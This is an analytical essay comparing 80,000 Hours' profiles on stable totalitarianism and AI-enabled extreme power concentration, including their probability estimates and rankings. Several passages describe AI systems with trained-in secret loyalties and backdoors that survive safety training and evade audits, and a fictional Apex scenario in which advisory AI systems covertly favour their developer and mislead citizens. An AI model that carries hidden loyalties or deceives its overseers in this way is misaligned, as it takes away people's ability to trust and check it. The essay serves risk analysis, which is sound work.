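# 80,000 Hours on stable totalitarianism and AI-enabled extreme power concentration

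## What the two profiles are and how they came to be written

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find where effort helps most. It publishes a ranked list of global problems, with an article on each called a problem profile. Two of these profiles concern the possibility that advanced AI will let a few people hold power over everyone else, perhaps permanently. Stephen Clare wrote the profile on stable totalitarianism, published in 2024. Rose Hadshar wrote the profile on extreme power concentration, which was published in 2025 and now ranks far above Clare's.

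### How 80,000 Hours chooses problems

A problem profile is for readers deciding what to work on, for whom the severity of a problem matters less than how much one more person could improve it, given what everyone else already does. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* asks readers to imagine the ideal division of the world's effort among all its problems, then look for where actual effort falls furthest short. The list is deliberately unusual because it favours neglected problems. Preventing engineered pandemics, for example, ranks near the top partly because it gets $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what climate change gets. The organisation admits that if everyone took its advice, it would have to draw up a different list.

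The ranking rests on scale, neglectedness and solvability. 80,000 Hours used to score solvability by verbal description and then gave it a numerical definition, which makes it possible to state how the criteria fit together:

- Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Solvability is the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve: 10% or more where progress is easy, perhaps 1% where it is slow.
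- Neglectedness is the fraction of a doubling that one more person brings.

Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person would do, provided that progress is roughly proportional to effort over small changes.

Neglectedness can dominate the product when a field is new. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend and containing systems that do not. One recruit therefore adds a thousandth of a doubling. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar reports knowing of only a few dozen people working on that problem. If the true number is 40, a recruit adds a fortieth of a doubling, or twenty-five times as much. Hadshar went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the problem could be a hundredth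 as important as preventing extinction and still compete because so few people work on it. A ratio of twenty-five does not quite support that. A wider count might, since the ratio would reach a hundred if at least 4,000 people worked on reducing the risks from AI, and 80,000 Hours says only that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide do. But few people may work in a field because nobody has found anything useful to do there, a possibility that Clare raises about totalitarianism.

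Neither profile gives a score for any of the criteria, so the final label is a judgement. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the organisation on how it reaches such judgements. Colleagues review every article, outside researchers comment on major drafts, and the staff regularly survey experts and advisers who share their values. For the problem list, one person gathers these views and decides the official position. 80,000 Hours names Forethought as one of its advisers. Hadshar works at this research organisation alongside Tom Davidson, and much of the 2025 material draws on his research. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen people, but it makes the high ranking weak as independent confirmation of the profile's argument.

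The list also depends on some contested premises, which 80,000 Hours states openly. The organisation expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, to arrive soon and transform the world. It gives heavy weight to future generations and to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It is also willing to prioritise problems where nobody yet knows what works. 80,000 Hours thinks a reader who rejects all of these premises would rank factory farming and global health higher and AI lower.

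### Four versions in three years

80,000 Hours published the first version, a short page by Benjamin Hilton titled *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, in September 2022. It relied on two earlier works. In a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes ended either in military defeat or when a new leader relaxed the system after the old one died or stepped down. He argued that news of life in freer countries encouraged this relaxation. Caplan feared that a totalitarian world government could last because it would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. Hilton took the idea of an enforced dystopia, a society that almost nobody in it wants and nobody can escape, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord counts such a society as an existential catastrophe if it closes off nearly all of humanity's potential, even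 though people survive.

Hilton thought Caplan's estimate of the risk was much too high, knew of nobody working on the problem full time, and mainly called for more research. AI was a small part of the page, alongside surveillance, lie detection and the politics of world government. 80,000 Hours marked the page "exploratory", its label for a shallow investigation, and rated the problem "sometimes recommended".

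Clare's full rewrite, again titled *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, first appeared on 19 June 2024, according to the audio edition from 80,000 Hours (2024). It made AI central to the argument. Clare judged that most plausible routes to a permanent totalitarian regime, and possibly all of them, involve advanced AI, and described a sequence in which a regime emerges, comes to dominate much of the world and then entrenches itself. Clare presented the piece to the organisation's newsletter subscribers that August in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*. In October 80,000 Hours posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and called the problem an "emerging challenge", meaning that it was potentially very pressing but that its nature was unclear and its solutions undeveloped. By then Clare had revised the text after readers commented on it, raising the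 risk estimate roughly a hundredfold from the original figure of about 1 in 30,000, which David Althaus discussed in *David Althaus's Shortform*.

In April 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping the world through the transition to AGI, and stopped investigating problems unconnected with it. The same month it published a brief profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*. A footnote acknowledges that the text is largely based on "AI-Enabled Coups", a research paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. The profile describes three ways in which a person or small group might seize control:

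- *AI developers seize control.* People inside a leading AI company deploy systems throughout the economy, the army and the government that keep a secret loyalty to them. Alternatively, they use powerful systems inside the company to gather enough wealth and resources for a hostile takeover.
- *Military coup.* Armed forces adopt AI-controlled weapons that obey orders unconditionally. Soldiers can mutiny when an order is unlawful, and such machines would not, so whoever commands their loyalty can use them against the state.
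- *Autocratisation.* A political leader, elected or not, uses AI surveillance and policing to put down every challenger.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group while the system seems to behave as intended. As evidence that this might be feasible, the profile cites "Sleeper Agents", a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and found that the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. The experiment did not test loyalty to a person, and 80,000 Hours claims only that the result is suggestive.

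Two months later, in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours put power grabs near the top of its ranking and explained why it had not simply moved stable totalitarianism up the list. It wanted to focus on the scenarios it thought most likely to be severe and urgent, and it worried about small groups gaining dangerous control in ways that nobody would call totalitarian. It was unsure whether power grabs might deserve more attention from job-seekers than AI takeover, its top problem since 2016, or might add little once people had dealt with the other problems on the list.

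In December 2025 a much longer text by Hadshar, *Extreme power concentration*, replaced the April profile. 80,000 Hours treats it as an update of the same article, though its title, argument and scope are different.

### Why "coups" became "power concentration"

Hadshar had helped to write the paper on coups, so the change of title came from someone who already took coups seriously, and still does. But in her interview with 80,000 Hours, which Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded the same month, she said she expected "messier and more continuous" developments to matter a good deal as well: who gets rich from AI, and whether ordinary people can still understand what is going on. She described her disagreement with Davidson as one of degree, in that both think wealth and public understanding matter but she gives them more weight.

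The broader title also helps expose a gap in the argument from coups. No institution today, not even the United States government, makes all of the important decisions about the future. Someone who seized such a government would be much closer to controlling the future but would still face every other government and company. Hadshar therefore treats a power grab as one possible step towards extreme concentration, or as the last step when power is already very concentrated, rather than as the outcome itself.

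Hadshar was also concerned that loud warnings about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade rivals to move first in self-defence. Her profile therefore recommends less adversarial wording and gives these two terms as an example, calling "power grabs" the "spicier" one. The milder term is also broader, because it includes cases where power becomes concentrated without anybody planning it.

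Hadshar presents the new framing as provisional. In *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post that announced the article in December 2025, she called the article a "waymarker" and described it as a systematic introduction for newcomers. She also thought it was one of very few accounts of the risk as a whole, because the best earlier papers, including "AI-Enabled Coups", each cover only some of the scenarios. People who work on the subject disagree about basic matters. Some worry only about one person or a handful holding unchecked power, while others worry about hundreds or thousands holding it. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure of power, some are thinking of the head of an AI company and others of a head of state.

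### Two outcomes that overlap

Clare defines totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy in which the state enforces the complete subservience of the whole population, usually through violence, surveillance and an official ideology. It is stable if it lasts for a very long time, though how long is a little uncertain. Clare writes of many millennia or perpetuity in the introduction, but of "centuries or millennia" further on. Hilton had specified a global regime, and Clare dropped that condition.

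Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people can make all of the important decisions about the future. Her definition does not require repression or a minimum duration.

A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would meet both definitions, and it is probably what most readers picture on hearing either phrase. If a small circle controlled every major decision but left everyone else rich, comfortable and free to complain, that would still be extreme power concentration, because nearly everyone would have lost any say in how things go, but it would not be totalitarian. Hadshar takes this possibility seriously, since rulers whose position is perfectly secure have less reason to silence critics.

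In the opposite case, which Clare calls "one country is lost", the government of a single large country buys, copies or steals the necessary technology and permanently subjugates its own population while other states carry on. This meets Clare's definition of stable totalitarianism but not Hadshar's definition of extreme power concentration, because people elsewhere still make important decisions. Clare thinks that capturing one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

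The two outcomes also differ in duration. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she was sceptical of claims that anything will last for ever, and that concentrated power would be worth preventing even if it lasted ten years. Ten years is far too short for a regime to count as stable in Clare's sense. Clare imagines an AI system enforcing a dictator's wishes long after the dictator has died. It is unclear whether this fits Hadshar's definition, because she restricts extreme power concentration to cases in which some humans hold power. She leaves rule by AI systems to other profiles, including the one on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. She concedes that the line between human and AI rule is somewhat arbitrary and says she draws it to keep the analysis manageable.

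Neither outcome contains the other, then, and a probability for stable totalitarianism is neither a minimum nor a maximum for extreme power concentration.

### Two ratings

80,000 Hours rates stable totalitarianism, the subject of Clare's profile, "sometimes recommended" and AI-enabled extreme power concentration, the subject of Hadshar's, "highest priority". Neglectedness cannot explain the difference, because stable totalitarianism was, if anything, the more neglected problem. Clare knew of nobody who worked solely on it, while Hadshar counted a few dozen people working on power concentration, though fewer full time. Both also acknowledge that governments, think tanks and civil society do a lot to keep power in check. Clare estimates very roughly that think tanks and similar bodies spend $10–100 million a year on this.

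Likelihood explains more of the difference between the two profiles. Clare says stable totalitarianism might rank among the most important problems if it didn't seem less likely than other catastrophes, and calculates its probability at below 1%. Hadshar gives no overall figure, but argues that some of the forces behind extreme concentration, such as the replacement of human workers, are "decently likely", and that some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could also help the humans who control them. The two problems also differ in how solvable they seem. Past totalitarian states fell to wars, uprisings and failed successions, which someone choosing a career can hardly influence, whereas Hadshar names technical jobs that look feasible, such as auditing AI models for hidden objectives.

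Some of the gap must also come from a change in the organisation's focus. Clare's rating dates from before the April 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI and Hadshar's from after it, so the two ratings do not come from a single comparison made at one time by one standard. Hadshar's profile also carries the "exploratory" label that Hilton's page had in 2022. The top rating is based on a belief about how much is at stake and how few people are working on the problem, and it comes with advice that most readers should only keep the risk in mind for now.

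The ranking has held through 2026. In July 80,000 Hours listed extreme power concentration second among its seven "core problems", below power-seeking AI systems and above engineered pandemics, and Hadshar's profile still had its "highest priority" rating in September. Stable totalitarianism is not among the core problems or the six "emerging priorities", which include gradual disempowerment and space governance. Clare's profile is still listed as further reading at the end of Hadshar's.

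## How a totalitarian regime could become permanent, and how likely that is

Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three steps to stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate the world or a large part of it, and entrench itself so that its rule is secure against rivals, resistance and the death of its leaders. Many regimes have managed the first step, and a few have partly managed the second. None has managed the third, but Clare thinks advanced AI might change that.

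### Emergence and domination

The first step needs little argument, because totalitarian states already exist. Clare cites V-Dem, a democracy research institute, which classes about half of countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. The world is also slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. These figures are only weak evidence about totalitarianism, since most autocrats do not try to control every part of their subjects' lives. But the argument requires only one totalitarian regime, which could arise in a country that is now a democracy.

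Conquerors have come closer to dominating the world than one might expect. The Mongols controlled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, the British Empire controlled about a quarter of both, and in the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments. Only the last example involves totalitarian states, and they did not act together because the Soviet Union and China had been rivals since the 1960s. Large-scale conquest has also been rare for the past fifty years, but Clare is not very reassured by this because fifty years is a short time and Russia has since invaded Ukraine.

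AI could make conquest easier by giving one state a decisive advantage, a lead in capabilities large enough to overpower all its rivals combined. The first state to control very capable AI could use it to speed up research into weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, widening its lead. Its armed forces could use AI to analyse intelligence, choose targets, disable enemy equipment and coordinate large numbers of autonomous weapons. Commanders dislike the idea of handing decisions to machines, but might do so if they saw their rivals reacting faster. A state with this advantage might not have to fight, since it could threaten other governments until they changed their policies or gave up control of critical systems.

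Clare cites the Gulf War as a precedent, in which American precision-guided weapons and computing power overwhelmed Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A state with a small nuclear arsenal can deter a much stronger one, so an aspiring world conqueror would need a way to disable every such arsenal or defend against it. Clare does not discuss this, though it would be a large part of any decisive advantage.

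A regime could also gain power without conquest by taking over an institution that is already powerful, as the Nazis did in Germany. A totalitarian leader who captured a great power today could oppress its population indefinitely and influence matters that affect everyone, such as how countries govern space. Capturing a strong world body would give a leader even more power. International institutions now enforce their decisions slowly and unevenly, but governments might strengthen them to manage trade, conflict or global risks. Someone could then take them over from within, as dictators have taken over democracies, and no foreign power would be left to apply pressure.

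### Entrenchment

Clare attributes the fall of past regimes to some combination of three forces, and explains how AI might counter each of them:

- *External competition.* Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. A regime with a decisive advantage could subdue its rivals, monitor everyone else's technological progress and crush anyone who began to catch up.
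- *Internal resistance.* Rival factions and popular movements can undermine a dictator, and military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust. AI surveillance and lie detection could expose conspirators before they had organised, and autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers who might disobey.
- *Succession.* Regimes sometimes liberalise or collapse after a dictator dies or steps down. The Soviet Union fell apart a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. An AI system in control of the army and the surveillance network could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death.

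The same technologies could help the opposition, for instance by making it easier to share information. Clare does not try to work out which effect would be larger.

The three forces also affect one another. In extracts from his essay on totalitarianism posted at Econlib (2005), Caplan describes a dilemma for any totalitarian state with free neighbours. If it shuts out foreign influence, it falls dangerously far behind its rivals. If it lets foreign influence in, its future leaders learn how much better life is elsewhere and may lose faith in the system. Competition from abroad therefore makes succession more dangerous. An AI successor might break this connection, because the regime could learn from foreigners without worrying that its next leader would be a reformer. It might then last a very long time without conquering anybody.

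### Whether an AI system could keep the same goals

All of this assumes that an AI system would keep pursuing the dictator's goals. Clare refers readers to "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the most extensive discussion of this question. Forethought's page on Shulman dates the paper to October 2022.

The paper starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. With AGI, a ruler could store a detailed specification of complex values digitally. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that a computer can detect and repair damage, would keep the record intact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. The three researchers think errors would be extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years. An institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action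 by intelligent beings would interrupt it.

Keeping a record intact is easier than ensuring that an AI system keeps acting on it. Training shapes the knowledge and aims of present systems together, and nobody can identify a separate file that contains the aims. Such a system might change its values as it learned. Good storage would solve most of the problem if a system's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, because it could then learn and improve without changing them. The dictator would also have to give the system the intended values first, which AI developers cannot yet do reliably.

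One remedy would be to stop the system from reasoning in ways that might alter its values. The paper considers an extreme version, in which the regime halts all progress in philosophy. A reader of the paper doubted that a regime could do this while technology kept advancing, because people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. If that is right, a regime might have to accept technological stagnation to keep its goals stable. A world government could do so, but a single country with ambitious rivals could not for long, so the paper's argument is most convincing for a regime that has already eliminated its competitors.

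### Four scenarios

Clare describes four ways in which the steps could fit together:

- *Global domination.* A totalitarian government gains a decisive advantage, for example by building an AI system powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a similar one, and uses it to subdue the world.
- *Centralised power drifts toward totalitarianism.* Governments peacefully give more authority to international institutions in order to reduce conflict and control dangerous technologies. Totalitarian actors then turn those powers to their own ends, suddenly or by degrees.
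- *Collapse of democracy.* Someone in a free country, or perhaps in a global institution, uses advanced AI to undermine democratic institutions, disempower rivals and become a dictator.
- *One country is lost.* A totalitarian government in a large country entrenches itself permanently at home, while the rest of the world carries on.

The regime is already totalitarian when it gains its advantage in the first scenario, but becomes totalitarian after gaining power in the second and third. Only the fourth scenario does not require the regime to have an advantage over others.

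### The two calculations

Clare has published two estimates of the probability, each the product of three numbers.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| First factor | 10%: at some point, someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge over rivals | 25%: future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible |
| Second factor | 3%: a totalitarian state is the first to invent it, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench their rule |
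| Third factor | 1%: the state manages to use AI to entrench its rule perpetually | 5%: they achieve a decisive advantage over their rivals and successfully entrench their rule |
| Product | 0.003%, about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

The revised numbers multiply to exactly 0.3125%, or 1 in 320, which is 104 times the original estimate. Clare's estimate rose even though the first calculation concerned an invention "at some point" and the second covers only about the next century.

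The factors in the two versions describe different events, so the table doesn't show that Clare became two and a half times as confident about the first factor, eight times as confident about the second and five times as confident about the third. The decisive advantage moved from the first factor to the third, and technical feasibility, previously part of the third, is now the whole of the first. The revised version no longer requires anyone to invent the technology first, and it counts attempts by any leader or group, whether or not they begin as totalitarians.

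Comparing the intermediate results is more informative. In the first version, the chance that a totalitarian state would gain a decisive advantage was 10% × 3%, or 0.3%, and the difficulty of lasting for ever then cut this by a factor of a hundred. In the revised version, 0.3% is the chance that a regime gains the advantage and also entrenches itself. The original numbers would produce that result only if entrenchment were certain to follow. So unless Clare now thinks entrenchment is almost guaranteed once a regime has a decisive advantage, the revision implies a much higher chance that a would-be permanent dictator gains one.

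A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the first version's estimate of 1 in 30,000 was far too low. The commenter asked whether an AI-powered totalitarian state would really need a decisive edge from the beginning, whether it could start as a democracy or even a corporation, and what justified putting the chance that it would become entrenched forever at only 1%. The revised calculation partly addresses the first two questions, since it does not require an initial lead and allows any group to make the attempt. 80,000 Hours does not say whose feedback prompted the update.

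The third question has only a partial answer. Clare says that success is unlikely because a dictator would have to solve technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and anticipate countless social and technological changes. These are good reasons for choosing a low number, but not for choosing 5% over 1% or 20%. At 20%, the overall risk would be 1.25%, above the profile's 1% ceiling. Clare says the right figure could be much higher or lower.

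The second factor looks more clearly too low. Clare gives only a one in four chance that anybody will attempt entrenchment within roughly the next century, even if technology makes it possible. But the profile describes several rulers who wanted to stay in power forever. Chinese emperors drank supposed elixirs of immortality. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly two decades by Clare's count, spent millions of state dollars on life extension. With about half the world's countries under autocratic rule, an attempt seems more likely than not. If an attempt were certain and the other two factors stayed the same, the result would again be 1.25%. Clare may have in mind only serious bids for permanent power, but the profile does not define an attempt.

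### The missing scenario

The revised third factor requires a decisive advantage over rivals. A regime that only wants to hold its own country doesn't need one, so the calculation appears to leave out cases where a totalitarian regime permanently controls only one country. This is a serious omission if, as Clare suspects, the capture of one powerful country is the most likely route.

It seems better to read 0.3% as an estimate only for regimes that achieve dominance, and to add some probability for those that do not. The calculation could still hold if "rivals" meant domestic opponents, whom any entrenched regime must defeat, but elsewhere in the profile Clare uses similar phrases for an advantage over other states or the rest of the world.

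How much to add is hard to judge. Taking over a single country is easier than taking over the world, but keeping control is harder because the regime would have neighbours who might want it gone. For centuries, it would need to deter invasion, keep up with foreign technology and prevent its own values from changing. It would also do less damage to the future as a whole, as Clare acknowledges, though a large part of humanity could still live under it. An estimate would therefore need to give both the probability of such a regime and the share of the future it would control.

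### Whether other countries would resist

Clare's 5% is low partly because he expects other countries to resist. A permanent totalitarian superpower would be bad for them, so most have a strong incentive to prevent one. David Althaus, who commented on the first version, was not convinced. He pointed out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War, and as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seem to do now.

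The evidence supports his claim that these autocracies cooperate. The Lowy Institute's *The rise of authoritarian cooperation* finds that their cooperation has sustained war efforts and propped up embattled regimes. But it also describes the group as transactional and leaderless, with competing interests and no shared plan for a different world order. The journalist Anne Applebaum, in *Autocracy Inc*, likewise calls these states a network rather than an alliance, with many conflicts and no common ideology. A commenter on Althaus's post expected such a loose coalition to dissolve once its opportunity passed, much as the victors of 1945 split into NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Althaus replied that a shared hatred of Western secular democracy might hold it together as long as the democracies remained influential.

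Dictators who help one another survive would not necessarily help one of them rule the world, since the others would have a great deal to lose, including their own power. Althaus's objection therefore only slightly weakens Clare's claim about resistance to global domination, which Clare kept in the revised profile. The objection is stronger against the idea that outsiders would stop a regime from entrenching itself at home, since friendly autocracies could supply the trade, weapons and surveillance technology the regime needed.

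Althaus was mainly concerned with regimes that control only part of the future. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or most of it. But he thought there was a considerably higher chance, perhaps more than 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a non-trivial fraction of the universe and cause enormous suffering indefinitely. He feared that religious or political fanatics might use AI to impose their beliefs on reality instead of giving them up when the evidence contradicted them.

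He also offered what he called a naive extrapolation that if autocracies produce 20–25% of the world's economic output, a coalition of them might control 20–25% of the future. The figure depends heavily on which countries count as autocracies. In V-Dem's data, the autocratic share of output was 46% in 2022, measured by purchasing power, but that includes countries whose governments hold elections, such as India. Most of these countries are far from totalitarian and could change a great deal before anyone had the means to make a regime permanent. The extrapolation is less useful as a forecast than as a reminder that a regime could matter without controlling the whole future.

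### Caplan's 5%

The best-known alternative estimate is Caplan's. In a passage he quoted at Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Clare's profile reproduces his conditional estimates in a note. His probability drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality changes his estimate much less, to 3% if parents remain free to choose how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

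Caplan's estimates also limit the probability he can consistently give to a single world state. If the number of countries could only fall to one or not fall at all, an overall risk of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single state. But some countries could also merge while others survive. If the risk in those cases is at least 0.1%, the chance he gives a single state can be at most about 20%.

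People at 80,000 Hours have tended to compare Caplan's figure with their own without adjusting for time. On an 80,000 Hours page, Hilton described it as a 5% risk of perpetual totalitarianism and objected that most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual, but Caplan asked only whether a regime would last a thousand years. In an 80,000 Hours newsletter, Clare put the risk at much less than 1% and added that others had estimated it as high as 5%, without mentioning the thousand-year period.

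Caplan's 5% and Clare's 0.3% are not directly comparable, even though Caplan's figure comes to a similar 0.5% or so per century if spread evenly over ten centuries. Clare's risk depends on advanced AI, which may arrive within decades, so there is no reason to expect the risk to be the same in every century. Caplan counts only world governments, whereas Clare's definition of stable totalitarianism includes a regime confined to one country. A government that collapsed after 1,500 years would count in full towards Caplan's estimate but would not meet the stricter of Clare's descriptions, which requires many millennia or perpetuity.

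## How AI could leave a few people in control

Clare's scenarios begin with someone who wants total power, while Hadshar starts from the fact that even very powerful people can't do whatever they like, because they depend on others. A president needs soldiers and officials, a company needs staff, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. Hadshar thinks AI could end this dependence, and that a small group might then make all the important decisions about the future, with or without a coup.

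### What automation changes

Technology has shifted power before. The printing press moved some of it from the church to city merchants, and factory machines moved some from landowners to capitalists. But each replaced only certain kinds of work, while AI might replace many kinds at once. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar expects this to lower the value of labour and raise the returns to capital, in extreme cases until wages collapse. Workers would lose bargaining power as well as income, because labour is a valuable thing that everyone has, that nobody can confiscate, and that people can withhold if they are angry enough.

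AI would also let small groups do things that now take enormous workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Somebody had to recruit all those people and convince them the work was acceptable. A company can copy an AI system as often as its computing power allows and train the copies to do things most people would refuse to do.

This would concentrate power only if some people had better AI than others. Hadshar expects access to be unequal because rich people and organisations can buy more computing power, and because developers may keep their best systems to themselves. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, could put one developer far ahead of the rest.

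Workers might not lose their bargaining power steadily. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar agreed that manual work may take longer to automate than office work, which would make manual workers more valuable for a time. She saw this as a chance to strengthen institutions before workers lose their bargaining power.

### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar's profile illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. This sets off an intelligence explosion, and within months rivals, including some in China, begin their own. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government merges all American AI development into a secret project run by a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.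 By this stage, Apex's technical lead and the government's fear of China have given the company a position inside the state.

By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China pull ahead, and the proposal fails. The council's AI systems all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex in ways less advanced models can't detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, usually from a weaker Apex or Paradox model. Economic dependence, secret loyalty and biased information now reinforce one another.

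In one scenario, the American economy has tripled by 2035 while others have stagnated. The executives could seize control of the council but don't need to, because their AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other members see.

The story contains no coup and almost no moment when anyone could say that power had changed hands. But a lot has to go wrong. For six years, the government has to let one supplier provide both its advice and the means of checking that advice. Apex's systems also have to stay too sophisticated for anyone else to inspect, even though its rivals start only months behind.

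### Power grabs

Coups normally need accomplices, and they almost never happen in mature democracies. Hadshar thinks a small group with a large AI workforce might stage one without anyone else's help. Her profile describes several ways to gain control of enough military AI to do so. As in the April profile, the systems might openly obey one official instead of the law, or they might be secretly loyal to someone. Each generation of systems could pass on a secret loyalty while helping to build the next. A company or country that was much better at cyberattacks than its rivals might hack many systems at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also treats a few people's exclusive access to dangerous capabilities as a separate risk factor.

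The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Small forces can succeed if the rest of the army believes they have already won, or is too uncertain or too afraid of bloodshed to intervene.

Secret loyalties are harder to judge. Testers might find them by trying out a system in many situations, studying its internal workings or looking for odd training data. But a company might refuse auditors the access they need, and if it were far ahead, nobody else might have an AI system good enough to inspect the company's models. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, her co-author on the coups paper, described a difficulty for the people planting the loyalties. An automated army would consist of hundreds of specialised systems, many of them built by contractors.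 A secretly loyal model would have to help design them all so that they ultimately answered to the same few people, while human engineers and other AI systems reviewed the designs. Davidson thought this might be impossible.

Armed forces also tend to buy new technology slowly. Hadshar found this more worrying than reassuring, because forces with little practice in vetting AI might rush to adopt it when a rival did. She wanted them to adopt it at a steady, moderate pace.

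In her profile, Hadshar also considers whether one actor could gain an overwhelming cognitive advantage, with so much skilled AI labour that it could outwit a whole country or secretly build its own army. She calls this "even more sci-fi" and thinks it would take a very large intelligence explosion.

### Wealth

Someone could also gain control by becoming so rich that existing institutions no longer matter. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call one version of this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that afflicts some countries with a lot of oil or diamonds. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If most revenue came from AI companies, that reason would disappear.

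Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. One explanation is that it already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived, which would be good news for today's democracies. Hadshar offered another, that Norway depends on oil much less than other oil states do. By her rough spoken estimates, oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats it as personal wealth. She expects AI's share of revenue to approach 100% eventually. Both explanations fit Norway, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more. A handful of countries is also weak evidence of what would happen at a level of dependence that no democracy has experienced.

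Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that pensioners and unemployed people can vote in democracies although they produce little. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States probably wouldn't abolish voting, but she feared that it would stop mattering. Parties might use biased AI systems to choose candidates who suited the technology companies, and the candidates might compete only over who offered the most generous handouts. Voters would get richer while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. She expected governments to redistribute some of the wealth, but people living on handouts would have nothing to withhold if the government stopped paying.

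In a more extreme scenario, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. About half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so a developer with a monopoly on AI that could replace that labour might earn trillions. If its economy kept growing faster than everyone else's, it would eventually produce nearly all of world output. An actor that began with half would pass 99% once its economy had doubled seven times relative to the rest.

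Reaching half of world output would be difficult. No country now has more than about a quarter, and one that started there would have to triple its economy while all others stood still, which is roughly what happens in the Apex story. According to Hadshar's notes, the leading country would also have to give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and ignore the danger that a faction at home might later use the same strategy against everyone else.

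A commenter on Hadshar's forum post *New 80k problem profile* thought her account left out the most important economic argument, the computer engineer Wei Dai's claim that AGI will greatly increase economies of scale. Human organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size because people find it hard to coordinate, but copies of a single AI system might not have this problem. Hadshar replied that a variety of specialised systems might outperform many copies of one, and that a huge uniform organisation could lose creativity and suffer the same failure everywhere at once. She also thought the argument led to extreme concentration only if one actor had much better AI than the others.

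Hadshar's doubts about uniformity are reasonable, but her last point seems hasty. If bigger organisations were always more efficient, a larger country could increase its lead over smaller ones even if their AI were equally good. She told Qureshi that human organisations stop growing at a certain size and that AI workforces would not face this limit, which is close to Dai's premise.

The remaining economic route is through space. If the first actor to send out probes could claim distant resources and defend them indefinitely, it could decide how humanity expands into the universe. Hadshar is very unsure about this, since latecomers might build faster probes and nobody knows whether defenders would have the advantage.

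### Losing sight of what is happening

Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful now, so Qureshi asked why they wouldn't unite to stop it. Hadshar answered that events might move too fast, or that people might not understand them in time. She calls the erosion of that understanding "epistemic interference".

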